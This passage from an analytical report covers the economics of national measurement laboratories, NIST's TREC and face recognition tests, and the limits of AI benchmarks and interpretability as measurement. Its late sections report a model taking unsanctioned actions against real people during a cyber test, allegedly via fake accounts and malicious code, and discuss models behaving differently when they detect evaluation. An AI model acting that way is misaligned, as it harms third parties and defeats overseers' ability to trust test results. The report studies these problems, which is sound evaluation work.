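1. About a third of the businesses that now use precise calibrations would find the foreign ones too costly and would settle for basic ones. The random variation in measurements would rise by 1%.
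2. Inspectors would wrongly reject 0.35% of good products instead of 0.30%.
3. Since testing would be less reliable, manufacturers would do 1.1% less of it. Britain spends £28.8 billion a year on such tests, so they would save £317 million.
4. More faults would go unnoticed, machinery would become a slightly worse investment, and firms would use less of it. Output in an economy of £1.2 trillion would shrink by 0.09%, or £1.1 billion.

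The net loss is £783 million a year (£1.1 billion minus £317 million), or £9.79 for each pound of public funding. The later steps come from a theoretical model of growth that uses some numbers from earlier NPL studies. Nobody could check the result directly, because a change of 0.09% would be too small to distinguish from the economy's ordinary fluctuations.

The rest of the benefit comes from helping firms to innovate, for which there is more direct evidence. In 2023 NPL had 429 regularly supported firms, those that had worked with it or bought its services in at least five years out of six. A statistical study by the consultancy Belmana suggested that the support led each firm to add 6.3 employees a year, who earned £4,080 more than they would have elsewhere. Surveyed customers said an innovation's benefits lasted about six years, or 5.12 years after discounting. Multiplying the number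 of firms, the added employees per firm, the extra pay and the discounted years gives about £57 million in extra wages.

Nayak and colleagues then doubled this sum because profits tend to rise by as much as wages. They doubled it again because a review of research spending had found that society gains about twice as much as the investing firm. They rounded the result to £225 million and subtracted the £55 million that firms spend on working with the laboratories. This leaves £170 million, or £2.13 for each pound of the government's £80 million. Three quarters of the £225 million comes from the two doublings. The extra wages alone would barely cover the firms' costs and contribute almost nothing towards the government's spending.

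Even the direct evidence may overstate the effect of support. Qureshi and colleagues report that regularly supported firms close at a rate of about 0.6% a year, compared with 2% in a matched control group and 5% among British businesses generally. But a firm must have survived at least five years to count as regularly supported. Unless the control firms had to meet the same requirement, that requirement explains some of the difference. Firms that can plan several years of joint research may also have been better managed from the start, and matching on size or industry would not fully correct for that.

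Adding the two streams and subtracting the public pound itself gives a net return of about £10.90. Over the five years of the spending review, NPL's economists expressed the same estimates in several ways:

| Measure | Closing the whole programme | Cutting part of it |
|---|---|---|
| Total benefit per £1 of public and private cost | £2.94 | £2.22 |
| Net benefit per £1 of public cost | £10.34 | £6.50 |
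| Net benefit per £1 of public cost, after deducting the rent NPL pays back to the government | £12.79 | £8.04 |

Qureshi and colleagues used the last row in their summary. Nayak and colleagues argued that public cost is the more meaningful denominator for a government, since attracting private investment is a good outcome. But a firm that spends more on testing has less to spend on something else, and the model implies £4.63 of private cost for every public pound. The first row is therefore the better guide for the country as a whole, and it is close to the European estimate of nearly 3 to 1.

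### What an extra pound would buy

The left-hand column of that table gives average returns, which describe the loss if the whole programme disappeared. No government is likely to close its national measurement laboratory, so Nayak and colleagues recommended using the marginal return, which describes the effect of a somewhat smaller budget. They set it at 66% of the average before subtracting the public cost. The 66% figure comes from a formula that allows for delay, discounting and the gradual loss of old knowledge, not from observing the effects of a real cut. The figure applies only if the government protects the money that maintains existing standards.

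The economists also considered a budget 29% larger. They assumed that, during the spending review, the extra money would bring more innovation but no more benefit from calibration. Britain's laboratories already cover about 75% of the internationally listed calibration areas, in line with other leading institutes, and only 14% of their users also rely on a foreign laboratory. On those assumptions, each extra pound would add between £0.40 and £1.13 in net benefit, far less than the estimated loss of £6.86 a year for each pound cut. The model does not include the value of new standards that new industries may eventually need.

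Estimates of the marginal return have varied widely. In 2009 Britain's National Measurement Office calculated that spending another £6 million on the same system, a 10% increase, would add £300 million to £400 million to the economy. That is £50 to £67 for each pound, several times even NPL's current estimate of the average return.

After years of declining funds, Mexico's national measurement institute, CENAM, sold 587 kinds of calibration and reference material in 2024, down from 665 in 2019. *The Economics of National Metrology Institutes* (Crespi, Filippo and colleagues, 2026) estimates what restoring the missing services would be worth. Most of the team worked for the Inter-American Development Bank rather than a measurement institute, although CENAM supplied the data.

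Crespi and colleagues model CENAM's services as inputs that commercial calibration laboratories combine. The more kinds of service there are, the less a laboratory has to spend to achieve the same result. The saving depends on σ, which measures how easily one service can substitute for another. Going from N₀ to N₁ services cuts the cost by 1 − (N₁/N₀)^(1/(1−σ)). They used CENAM's prices and sales to estimate σ at about 1.31, which gives a saving of 33%. They calculated that the laboratories would then produce 8.6% more and that Mexican GDP would rise by $35.8 million a year.

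The formula is very sensitive when σ is close to 1. With σ at 2, the saving would be 12% instead of 33%. The margin of error around the estimate runs from below 1, where the formula no longer makes sense, to about 1.75, where the saving is 15%. Crespi and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations with different values for the main parameters and reported that their conclusions held. Mexico probably did lose something valuable when its catalogue shrank, but $35.8 million is a rough estimate of the loss.

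### Gains at home and gains over rivals

These studies mostly support what the first section called the productivity reading of competitive infrastructure. Public measurement saves firms money, and even the more cautious calculations usually show that the benefits exceed the costs. The studies offer much less support for the claim that public measurement helps one country outcompete another.

NPL's calibration estimate comes closest, because it compares a domestic laboratory with foreign ones. If NPL closed, two thirds of the businesses that use precise calibrations would get them from abroad. The £1.1 billion is therefore the value of having the laboratory nearby, not the value of precise measurement itself. This is a national benefit, but it does not come at the expense of the Netherlands, though the Dutch institute would gain customers from NPL's closure.

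Robertson and Swanepoel gave a more strategic reason to keep a laboratory at home. A country that relies on foreign institutes could face high prices or deliberate delays if a competitor controls its access. They offered no example of this happening. On their argument, a domestic laboratory is a form of insurance, and a benefit-cost study of normal years would not capture that value.

The most relevant missing evidence is about market share. Link and Scott noted that growth in market share is hard to attribute to any single cause, so the NIST studies mostly counted avoided costs. Those studies therefore cannot show whether American firms took business from foreign ones because of NIST. Link's meter study excluded exports from its calculation for household meters, and NPL's doubling to account for spillovers does not separate benefits to British firms from benefits to their foreign competitors.

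Some evidence links standards and quality policies to exports, but it has other explanations. The British study of standards and growth found that companies using standards were twice as likely to export as the average firm of the same size. However, foreign customers often demand compliance, so a firm may adopt standards because it has decided to export. Crespi and colleagues cite research from Uruguay, where policies to improve quality in the dairy industry contributed to a long rise in exports. A small country can gain a great deal by showing that it meets its customers' requirements, even if it has no power to set them.

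## NIST's open tests of search and face recognition software

NIST tests software as well as physical instruments, and two of its programmes are the closest precedents for government testing of AI. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which began in 1992, compares search systems. NIST has also run a series of face recognition tests since about 2000. Foreign developers could enter both programmes, so they offer some evidence on who benefits when one country pays for a test that anyone can take.

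### Why funders wanted scores

Both programmes use the common-task method, in which many teams attempt the same problem on the same data and an outsider scores the results. *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) credits the method's success to Charles Wayne of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. After the AI boom of the late 1970s ended in a bust, Wayne restarted American funding for speech and language research in the mid-1980s by building it around evaluation. Church and Hestness wrote that "no other sort of program could have been funded at the time."

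A score is useful to funders who cannot judge the technology themselves. Contractors cannot pick examples that favour their own system, and funders can show a falling error rate to a sceptical superior. According to a talk abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2011), the method began as a protection against fraud, then turned out to speed up communication between researchers and make it easier for newcomers to enter the field.

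In 1957 Cyril Cleverdon of the Cranfield College of Aeronautics in England compared four indexing systems by having people use each one to look up 400 queries with known answers. But the collections available for such tests stayed small for decades. *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010) describes how this held back the field. In the late 1980s Gerard Salton, a leading search researcher, tried to persuade the online service DIALOG to adopt his statistical methods, but DIALOG hesitated because nobody had tried them on a large collection.

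Around 1990 Wayne asked Donna Harman, a computer scientist at NIST, to build a large test collection for a DARPA programme. She assembled about 750,000 documents, roughly 60 times as many as the largest collection in common use. She then suggested giving the collection to everyone and holding a workshop to compare results.

### How TREC works

Each round takes a year:

1. In November researchers propose tasks, which TREC calls tracks, and a NIST committee chooses among them.
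2. Around March the organisers release the documents.
3. In May or June they release the questions. Each team runs its system and returns a ranked list of documents for every question, usually within six to eight weeks, which leaves little time to adjust the system.
4. Judges, many of them former intelligence analysts, decide which documents are relevant. They cannot read 750,000 documents for each question, so they read a pool made up of the top 100 or so from each system.
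5. NIST scores all the lists against the same judgements and releases the results in the autumn. The teams meet in November to discuss them, and the questions and answers later go online for anyone to use.

The usual score, mean average precision, is higher when a system ranks relevant documents near the top. If three documents are relevant to a question and a system ranks them 1st, 3rd and 6th, the shares of relevant documents down to each of those ranks are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, which average 0.72. If the system ranked the third relevant document 4th instead of 6th, the average would be 0.81. Mean average precision is the mean of these averages over all the questions.

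With pooling, judges never see a relevant document that none of the original systems found, so a later system that finds it gets no credit.

Scores improved quickly at first. The team behind Salton's SMART system retested each year's version on the 1992 collection and found average gains of 20% to 25% a year up to 1997. Participation grew from 25 organisations in 1992 to 117 in 2005. TREC told participants not to advertise themselves as the winners, and Rowe and colleagues found that participants were unusually open about their failures. Companies could adopt the methods that worked. The search engine Inktomi, for example, grew out of a formula that a retired Berkeley researcher had published at TREC.

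### The economic study of TREC

NIST commissioned the study from RTI International, and Link, who had estimated the value of NIST's electricity-meter work, was one of its four authors. They estimated that TREC cost $29.0 million from 1991 to 2009, in 2009 prices. NIST paid $11.2 million, DARPA $5.9 million, and other agencies, including the National Security Agency and the CIA, $10.1 million. Organisations outside government covered the other $1.9 million. One passage in the study gives the total as $41.7 million, but the yearly figures add up to $29.0 million, and Link, Rowe and Wood (2011) used about $29 million in a later working paper.

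The benefits were harder to estimate because researchers could not say what they would have spent without TREC, since many would have worked on something else. The economists therefore used a bidding game. They asked each respondent whether TREC had contributed at least a certain sum to their organisation's research, then raised or lowered the sum until the answer changed.

The opening sum depended on the size of the organisation. For a company, it was $200,000 plus half the cost of its search researchers, at about $146,000 each, for each year it had used TREC. A firm with ten search researchers and five years of use would first see a figure of about $4.7 million.

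The 93 American respondents' organisations reported a total of $105 million in benefits. Scaling this up to include American companies and universities that had not replied raised the total to $153 million. After discounting at 7%, the benefits were 3.35 times the costs using the reported total and 5.07 times using the scaled-up one.

Several features of the survey probably inflated these ratios. Rowe and colleagues acknowledged that the opening figure in a bidding game can influence the final answer, and that people who had benefited from TREC were more likely to respond. They also assumed that without NIST nobody would have created a similar programme in nearly two decades, although they thought another government might eventually have done so. A few large companies dominate the total. The highest single valuation was $27.6 million, about a quarter of all reported benefits, and without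 it the lower ratio would be roughly 2.5.

The largest omission, the time that web searchers saved, works in the other direction. Respondents' estimates implied that people using web search engines took about half as long to find what they needed in 2009 as in 1999, and respondents attributed 32% of the improvement to TREC. By those figures, TREC saved Americans up to 3.15 billion hours. The economists were sensible to leave these hours out of the ratios, because the respondents were guessing and people with worse search engines would probably have searched less.

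A return of 3 to 1 is far below the 41 to 1 that Link found for electricity meters, but it is based on a fuller count of costs, including those paid by other agencies. Even if the benefits had been half as large as reported, they would still have covered the costs.

### American and foreign users of TREC

The ratios cover only American benefits, but 153 people at foreign organisations also answered the survey. Rowe and colleagues compared the American and foreign respondents in an appendix. The comparison provides unusually direct evidence on whether a country can gain from a test it gives away.

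| Average value of TREC to the respondent's organisation | American | Foreign |
|---|---|---|
| Search and software companies | $6.54 million (13 answers) | $0.32 million (7 answers) |
| Universities and academic laboratories | $0.41 million (52 answers) | $0.33 million (100 answers) |

Foreign universities gained about as much as American ones, but American companies reported twenty times the value that foreign companies did. The company figures come from only 20 people, and the bidding game used larger sums for larger firms, so the true gap may be much smaller. It is still plausible that American companies gained more, because the United States had a large search industry that could turn published research into products and hire the students who had trained on TREC data.

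By 2008, foreign researchers were using TREC's resources slightly more than American researchers were, after years of using them less. Organisers in Europe, Japan and India also set up similar workshops, mostly for searching in their own languages or across several. American companies lost nothing from this, because they could read the results too.

### How NIST tests face recognition

In the face recognition tests, developers send their software to NIST, and the test photographs stay there. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* describes a round in which mostly commercial suppliers submitted prototypes as compiled programs, which NIST could run without seeing how they worked. NIST ran them on police mugshots, profile views, webcam photographs and "wild" images. Nobody outside NIST needs to handle the photographs, and developers cannot tune their programs to the test images because they never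 see them.

One-to-one face recognition software checks whether two photographs show the same person, as at a passport gate. One-to-many software searches a database for a match to a photograph, as when police investigate a crime. A false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person, and a false positive is a match between two different people.

Acceptable error rates depend on the job. A program that wrongly matches one pair of faces in a million would hardly ever admit an impostor at a passport gate. If the police used it to compare one photograph with a database of 12 million people, it would produce about 12 wrong matches.

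### The 2019 study of demographic differences

In December 2019 Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, reported how these errors varied with age, sex, and race or country of birth. According to the Security Industry Association (2020), a trade body, their study covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers and used 18 million images of 8 million people.

Most of the algorithms performed differently for different demographic groups. False positive rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually varied by a factor of less than 3. In one-to-one tests, many algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces more often than white ones. In one-to-many searches of American mugshots, African American women had the highest rate of false positives. A wrong match in such a search can make an innocent person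 a suspect.

Some algorithms from Asian developers had no such gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that the gap depends partly on the photographs used in training. NIST could make this comparison only because foreign firms had taken part.

The industry emphasised the best results. The Security Industry Association pointed out that differences between groups were "undetectable" in the most accurate technologies. *The Critics Were Wrong*, published by ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, made the same argument about one-to-many searches. It also noted that the worst algorithms missed up to 99% of true matches, because NIST accepts entries from anyone, including small research groups with no product. Both the industry and its critics could cite the study accurately. A police force should look up the results for the specific algorithm it plans to buy, because the average and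 best results don't show how well that algorithm performs.

NIST has since made such comparisons routine. Its *FRTE Demographics* page has a table, last updated in March 2025, showing how each one-to-one algorithm's errors vary by age, sex and race. The one-to-many results show variations by sex and region of birth. Large gaps in a developer's results are now public, but publication alone does not show that the gaps have narrowed.

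### The tests today

NIST later split the programme in two, according to its *Face Technology Evaluations* page. The Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) deals with who is in a picture. The Face Analysis Technology Evaluation covers other questions, such as how old someone looks or whether a passport photograph blends two faces.

Developers can submit new versions throughout the year, and the published rankings list hundreds of programs. In July 2024, a program from the Japanese company NEC was among the best at one-to-many search, missing 0.15% of matches at a set rate of false alarms, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reported that the March 2026 one-to-one update included the first entry from Vietnam's FPT Telecom and a strong result for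 the American company ROC, but that the leaders had otherwise barely changed since January.

TREC discouraged participants from boasting about their results, but face recognition companies advertise theirs freely. In August 2026 the French supplier IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced "top results" in the one-to-many test. ROC (2025) used its scores to present itself as the leading American-made option for border control and investigations.

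### Chinese and Russian developers near the top

American firms have often trailed foreign ones. In August 2020 China's Deep Glint led the one-to-one table, with the Russian developer VisionLabs close behind, according to Biometric Update's *Deep Glint and VisionLabs lead latest NIST biometric facial verification report*. In May 2022 two Chinese companies, SenseTime and CloudWalk, led the one-to-many table, ahead of America's Paravision, according to Biometric Update's *Top performing developers steady in updated NIST facial recognition 1:N test results*. By then the Commerce Department, which oversees NIST, had put both Chinese companies on its export blacklist over the surveillance of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. NIST's results therefore in effect endorsed the products of companies whose access to American technology the department was restricting.

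The best argument against opening the tests to foreign developers is that it helps them compete with American companies. A high score from a respected American laboratory helps a foreign company sell to governments that cannot run their own tests, and some of those sales may displace American products. Foreign developers can also use regular scores to learn which of their ideas are working.

But the Chinese firms received only their error rates and rankings, not NIST's photographs or their American competitors' code. SenseTime had its own data and engineers and would probably have improved without NIST, though perhaps a little more slowly.

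Companies from rival countries volunteered working software, and NIST measured how good it was. This gave the United States information it could hardly have obtained otherwise, though its intelligence value is limited because a company can submit a laboratory prototype and withhold its best system. The tests also gave American developers a more demanding target than a domestic contest would have. Biometric Update's *ROC biometrics post 'best in the West' accuracy on latest NIST FRTE* reported one of ROC's results as second "among Western providers". A ranking that includes Chinese products shows buyers who avoid them how much accuracy they are giving up.

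On balance, openness probably strengthened the United States as a buyer of the technology and as the country that sets the test. Developers around the world now compete on tests designed in the United States, which is what advocates of the market reading of competitive infrastructure hope for. But the high scorers who gained commercially were often French, Japanese or Chinese companies. Nobody seems to have estimated the net effect on American firms' sales.

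### Limits of the precedent for general-purpose AI

Whether two photographs show the same person has a definite answer that does not change over time. NIST can therefore track the accuracy of one company's face recognition algorithms on a single scale, as Grother did for ROC's from 2017 to 2026. Relevance in search is a vaguer idea than identity, but a judge can still decide it one document at a time. A general-purpose model may both write software and advise patients, and no single definition of an error covers both tasks. Even for one ability, it is often unclear whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests.

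Leading AI models are also harder for outsiders to access. A face recognition company can hand over a compiled program that NIST runs on its own computers, and the program stays the same until the company submits another. Most leading AI companies keep their best models on their own servers, so an outside tester usually has to send them the questions, which may end up in the training data for the next model. The company can also change the model, or the tools and instructions around it, soon after the test. A government could ask for a copy of the model instead, but it would need expensive computers to run it and strict security to protect it.

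TREC ran into a related problem as the web grew. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, praised it for reviving research on search, but told Rowe and colleagues that it had less influence on web search from the early 2000s, when its collections fell behind those of the search companies. A public tester with much less data and computing power than the industry may set problems that the industry has already moved beyond.

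The method transfers more easily to narrow uses of AI. In 2011 NIST described a TREC task of searching doctors' notes for patients with a history of smoking. One doctor might record this history as "heavy tobacco use" and another as "occasional smoker". A hospital could test a general-purpose model on the same task, with hidden answers and a score that is meaningful to the people who would use the model.

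## Whether AI evaluation and interpretability can serve as measurement

Government testers want to know about a model's performance on narrow tasks, such as finding smokers in doctors' notes, and about broader properties, such as its skill at reasoning or its tendency to deceive. If the watt-hour is a guide, measuring such a property would require a defined quantity, repeatable results, a stated uncertainty, a reference shared by laboratories, and good reason to think the test measures the property it is named for.

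In January 2026 NIST released NIST AI 800-2, draft voluntary guidance on how to choose an automated benchmark, run it and report the results. NIST wrote in its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

### What a score refers to

GSM8K is a benchmark of school mathematics word problems, and a program marks an answer correct if it exactly matches the stored one. Researchers treat the score as evidence of multi-step mathematical reasoning. To agree, a reader has to accept a definition of reasoning, the use of school problems to represent it, and the marking rule.

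In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined whether language model benchmarks measure what they claim to measure. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. Of these papers, 78.2% defined the property they tested, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and only 53.4% offered evidence that their benchmark was valid.

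More than a quarter of the benchmarks included questions that researchers picked because they were easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues gave the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score is a poor guide to how well it calculates with larger numbers.

When two experts coded the same paper for the review, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean agreeing about 76% of the time. The review's percentages are therefore approximate. They also describe academic papers up to 2024, whose tests may be better or worse than those that companies and governments run today. Even so, the gap between 16% and what is normal in a calibration laboratory is too large for coding errors to explain.

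### How much a score can vary

Suppose a model answers 160 of 200 questions correctly, a score of 80%. If the questions are a random sample from a larger set, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.8 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, about 5.5 points, so the model's accuracy on the larger set could plausibly be between 74.5% and 85.5%.

Suppose a rival scores 84% on a different 200 questions. The two uncertainties combine as they would in a chain of calibrations, giving a margin of about 7.5 points on the difference. The rival could be anywhere from 3.5 points worse to 11.5 points better. Each model would have to answer about 710 questions before a 4-point lead exceeded the margin.

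Giving both models the same questions reduces the margin of error without adding questions, because an unusually hard or easy selection then affects both. Suppose both models get the same 158 of the 200 questions right and the same 30 wrong, and the rival gets 10 of the 12 on which they differ. The totals are still 160 and 168, but the margin on the difference is now 1.96 × √(12 − 8²/200) / 200, or 3.3 points, so the 4-point lead is reasonable evidence that the rival is better at such questions. Using the same questions helps less when the models fail on different ones. If these two had differed on 40 questions, with the same totals, the margin would be 6.2 points.

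All these margins assume that the evaluator cares about the larger set. NIST's *New Report*, which introduced NIST AI 800-3, a publication on statistical models, in February 2026, distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed list of questions, while generalized accuracy is performance on all similar questions. A model that gives the same 160 right answers every time has a benchmark accuracy of exactly 80%, with no margin, but its generalized accuracy is still uncertain by 5.5 points. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the list without good evidence that they differ on similar questions. Evaluators often report one figure without specifying which kind of accuracy they mean.

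Repeating a test reduces only part of the uncertainty in its result. Suppose two models each score 80%, with a margin of error of 5.5 points. One always gets the same questions right, while the other has an 80% chance of success on every question, every time. Running the same test ten times would cut the second model's margin to about 1.8 points but leave the consistent model's at 5.5, because only new questions could reduce it. A buyer can also learn which tasks to keep away from the consistent model, but can never be sure the other will succeed on a given task.

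NIST found a milder version of this contrast in real data. A set of models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. Compared with the logic task, the models performed more consistently across repeated attempts at the same table question, but their success varied more from question to question.

NIST used generalized linear mixed models to separate these effects. These estimate an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question. In the simplest form, log(p/(1 − p)) = ability − difficulty, where p is the chance of a correct answer. An AI model with an ability of 2 would have about an 80% chance of answering a question of difficulty 0.6 correctly, and an even chance on one of difficulty 2. NIST applied the method to 22 leading models on three benchmarks. It gave narrower margins of error than simple averages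 but required more assumptions.

The estimates also showed that in GPQA-Diamond, a set of advanced science questions, how difficult models found a question was only weakly related to the difficulty its writer had assigned. Either people and models find different questions hard, or the writers' labels are unreliable. Evaluators should therefore be wary of relying on a question's label to call it "expert-level".

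None of this needs new mathematics. The slides for a statistician's talk, *Measuring LLM Effectiveness*, describe generalized linear models as about 50 years old and able to handle nearly every variation of the problem. Evaluators could fix much of their reporting within months if customers and journals insisted on it.

Repeatability is harder to achieve when a model works as an agent, taking many steps with software tools. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urged NIST to consider the reliability of agents as well as their accuracy. In one test, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and left internet access on. In nine of the 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according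 to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A single run would probably have missed this behaviour. If the runs were independent, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%.

### Failures that more questions cannot fix

A high score may reflect memory if the model saw the test questions during training. Reusing data from earlier benchmarks increases this risk, and 42.6% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review did so. Models that can search the web may also find the answers during the test. The AI company Hugging Face told NIST in *2025 HF Comments on NIST TEVV RFI* (2025) that public sources contained roughly 3% of benchmark questions, and that performance fell by 15% once researchers removed the leak. The fall presumably applies only to the leaked questions, since 3% of the questions could not change a high overall score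 that much. If so, the leak raised the overall score by less than half a percentage point, but a model that had trained on a whole benchmark could gain far more.

NIST keeps its test questions secret so that models cannot be trained on them, as it did with the photographs in its face recognition tests. In July 2026 it launched a programme that tests models on data they have not encountered, beginning with models that process both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Secrecy no longer protects a test once its questions become known, so the agency will have to keep writing new questions and show that they are as hard as the old ones.

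Results also depend on how the evaluator poses the questions. Bean and colleagues point out that language models are sensitive to small changes in wording, and 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed required a particular output format that can cause a model to make mistakes. A low score may mean that the model formatted its answers badly. Exact matching, which 81.3% of the benchmarks used at least in part, can mark "one half" wrong when the stored answer is 0.5. An evaluator can use a second language model as the judge, but then has to find out how often the judge is wrong. A model with a search engine and a code interpreter may also pass tests that it fails without them. Keller and colleagues listed the effects of prompts and task design among the questions that NIST has yet to answer.

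The most troubling failure for safety testing is that a model may recognise the test and behave differently because of it, whereas the current through an electricity meter does not depend on whether a technician is watching. Newer Anthropic models behaved better after the British incident, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The newer models may have been better trained, or they may have been more aware that they were being evaluated. More runs of the same test could not settle this, because the models would behave well under either explanation.

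Finally, models become too capable for the tests to measure. In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Mythos 5 to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities (METR, 2026). The model succeeded on some that no public model METR had previously evaluated could do, and METR could not set the limit. METR did conclude that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate multi-week research projects at the frontier, but it had to rely partly on background knowledge and information from Anthropic. Errors in the answer key also matter near the top of a benchmark, since a perfect model scores 97% if 3% of the stored answers are wrong.

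These problems explain why AI testing still lacks a common reference. The ability scores in NIST's statistical models are not a fixed unit, because their values depend on which questions and AI models the analysis includes. A temperature scale has fixed points, such as the melting point of ice, that any laboratory can reproduce. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a fixed set of questions, which loses its value once developers train on it. Laboratories could instead download the same frozen model, run the same test on it and compare results, much as metrologists do with a standard meter sent from one laboratory to another. This would show whether the laboratories agree, though they might all be measuring the wrong thing.

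### What interpretability researchers measure

Interpretability may avoid some of these failures. A model that detects a test can change its answers, but the calculations that produced them may be harder to disguise. So far, interpretability methods produce different kinds of output, such as written descriptions of what activates part of a model, diagrams of how parts affect each other, and records of what changes when someone switches a part off. Researchers have no agreed unit for combining these into a measure of how well they understand a model.

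Researchers also disagree about which parts to study. A neuron in a language model produces a number, its activation, for each piece of text. The model multiplies a fixed list of numbers by that activation and adds the result to its running calculation. Early researchers found neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things, most famously one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many concluded that networks represent unrelated concepts with the same neurons when they have too few neurons to give each concept its own, which is called superposition. They therefore trained a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to translate the activations into a longer list of features, and studied the features instead.

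Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped to find the original evidence for superposition and now thinks he misread it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activations) in one open model have one main job, and that about 7% have two related jobs. Arora, Wu and colleagues had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), that neurons give as sparse a description of a model as autoencoder features do.

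*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which Anthropic published in November, examines what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron became active both for a question about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems to have two unrelated functions if only its inputs are considered, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely.

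Other results point the other way. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, a study of the older image model AlexNet, found neurons a poor basis for explanation compared with combinations of them. And inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, checked a result from Goodfire's companion paper, by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, on 23 open models. The recent findings count different things:

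| Source | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI project from 2023, as Cammarata recalls it | Neurons that were interpretable on the most generous measure | 1.7% |
| Cammarata | Neuron poles with one main job | About 90% |
| Shone and Dunlap | Sampled cases in which a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once | About 1% or fewer |
| Tigges and colleagues | Neuron activations they had to keep for the model's prediction error to rise by only 2.9% | 7.8% |
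| inneratom-ai | The same share in the Gemma 3 family, using the same 2.9% limit | 37.9% in the smallest model, 21.5% in the largest |

Nobody can convert one of these figures into another. The increase from 1.7% to about 90% in three years reflects different models and better tools, but also a different definition of success. Cammarata acknowledges that his number depends on how weak an activation he counts and what he regards as one thing, and he is wary of applying the same threshold to every neuron. His automated tool also made mistakes, such as listing unrelated jobs for a neuron associated with the Titanic because it failed to detect that the next word was often "boat".

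The last two rows come closest to measurement. Tigges and colleagues specified their procedure clearly enough that an outsider repeated it on other models within three weeks and discovered that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each piece of text, but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. The 2.9% limit is arbitrary, but a measurement standard can be arbitrary, as the length of the metre bar was. A more serious difficulty is that the share of neurons a model needs is not the same as how well people understand it.

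Tigges and colleagues tested understanding more directly. They had AI agents write a description of each neuron, then gave it to another model, which had to predict whether the neuron would become active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time. But it only had to tell relevant passages from random text, and even a rough description, such as "places in Colorado", would usually be enough for that. In a harder test, the researchers replaced strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This reversed 73% of the reversible damage from switching the neuron off.

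A thermometer maker can check an instrument in melting ice because the ice's temperature is known. Interpretability researchers rarely have a known answer to check their methods against, but they can create one by training a model to have a hidden behaviour and asking an auditor to find it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons helped an auditor find such behaviour. These exercises could become a kind of calibration, although a planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that arose by itself.

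The same work shows what an internal test could add. Developers sometimes use "unlearning" methods to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, then check that it can no longer answer the relevant questions. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge without removing it. On benchmark scores alone, those methods would have appeared successful. But the neurons usually detected harmful text less well than ordinary classifiers trained on labelled examples. A government that funds interpretability is still paying for research into instruments and cannot yet expect a testing service.

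### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

A safety claim about a leading model draws on all these kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, released in August 2026, covers catastrophic risks from its models, including Mythos 5. It makes eight claims about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to notice is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support this claim, including experience with earlier models and an assessment of the current ones. Anthropic considers such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each line of evidence taken alone.

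Several moderately strong pieces of evidence can support a strong conclusion, but only if they would not all fail for the same reason. One possible shared reason, which Anthropic lists among its limitations, is that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. If models behaved well only under observation, both the assessment of current models and the experience with earlier ones could be misleading.

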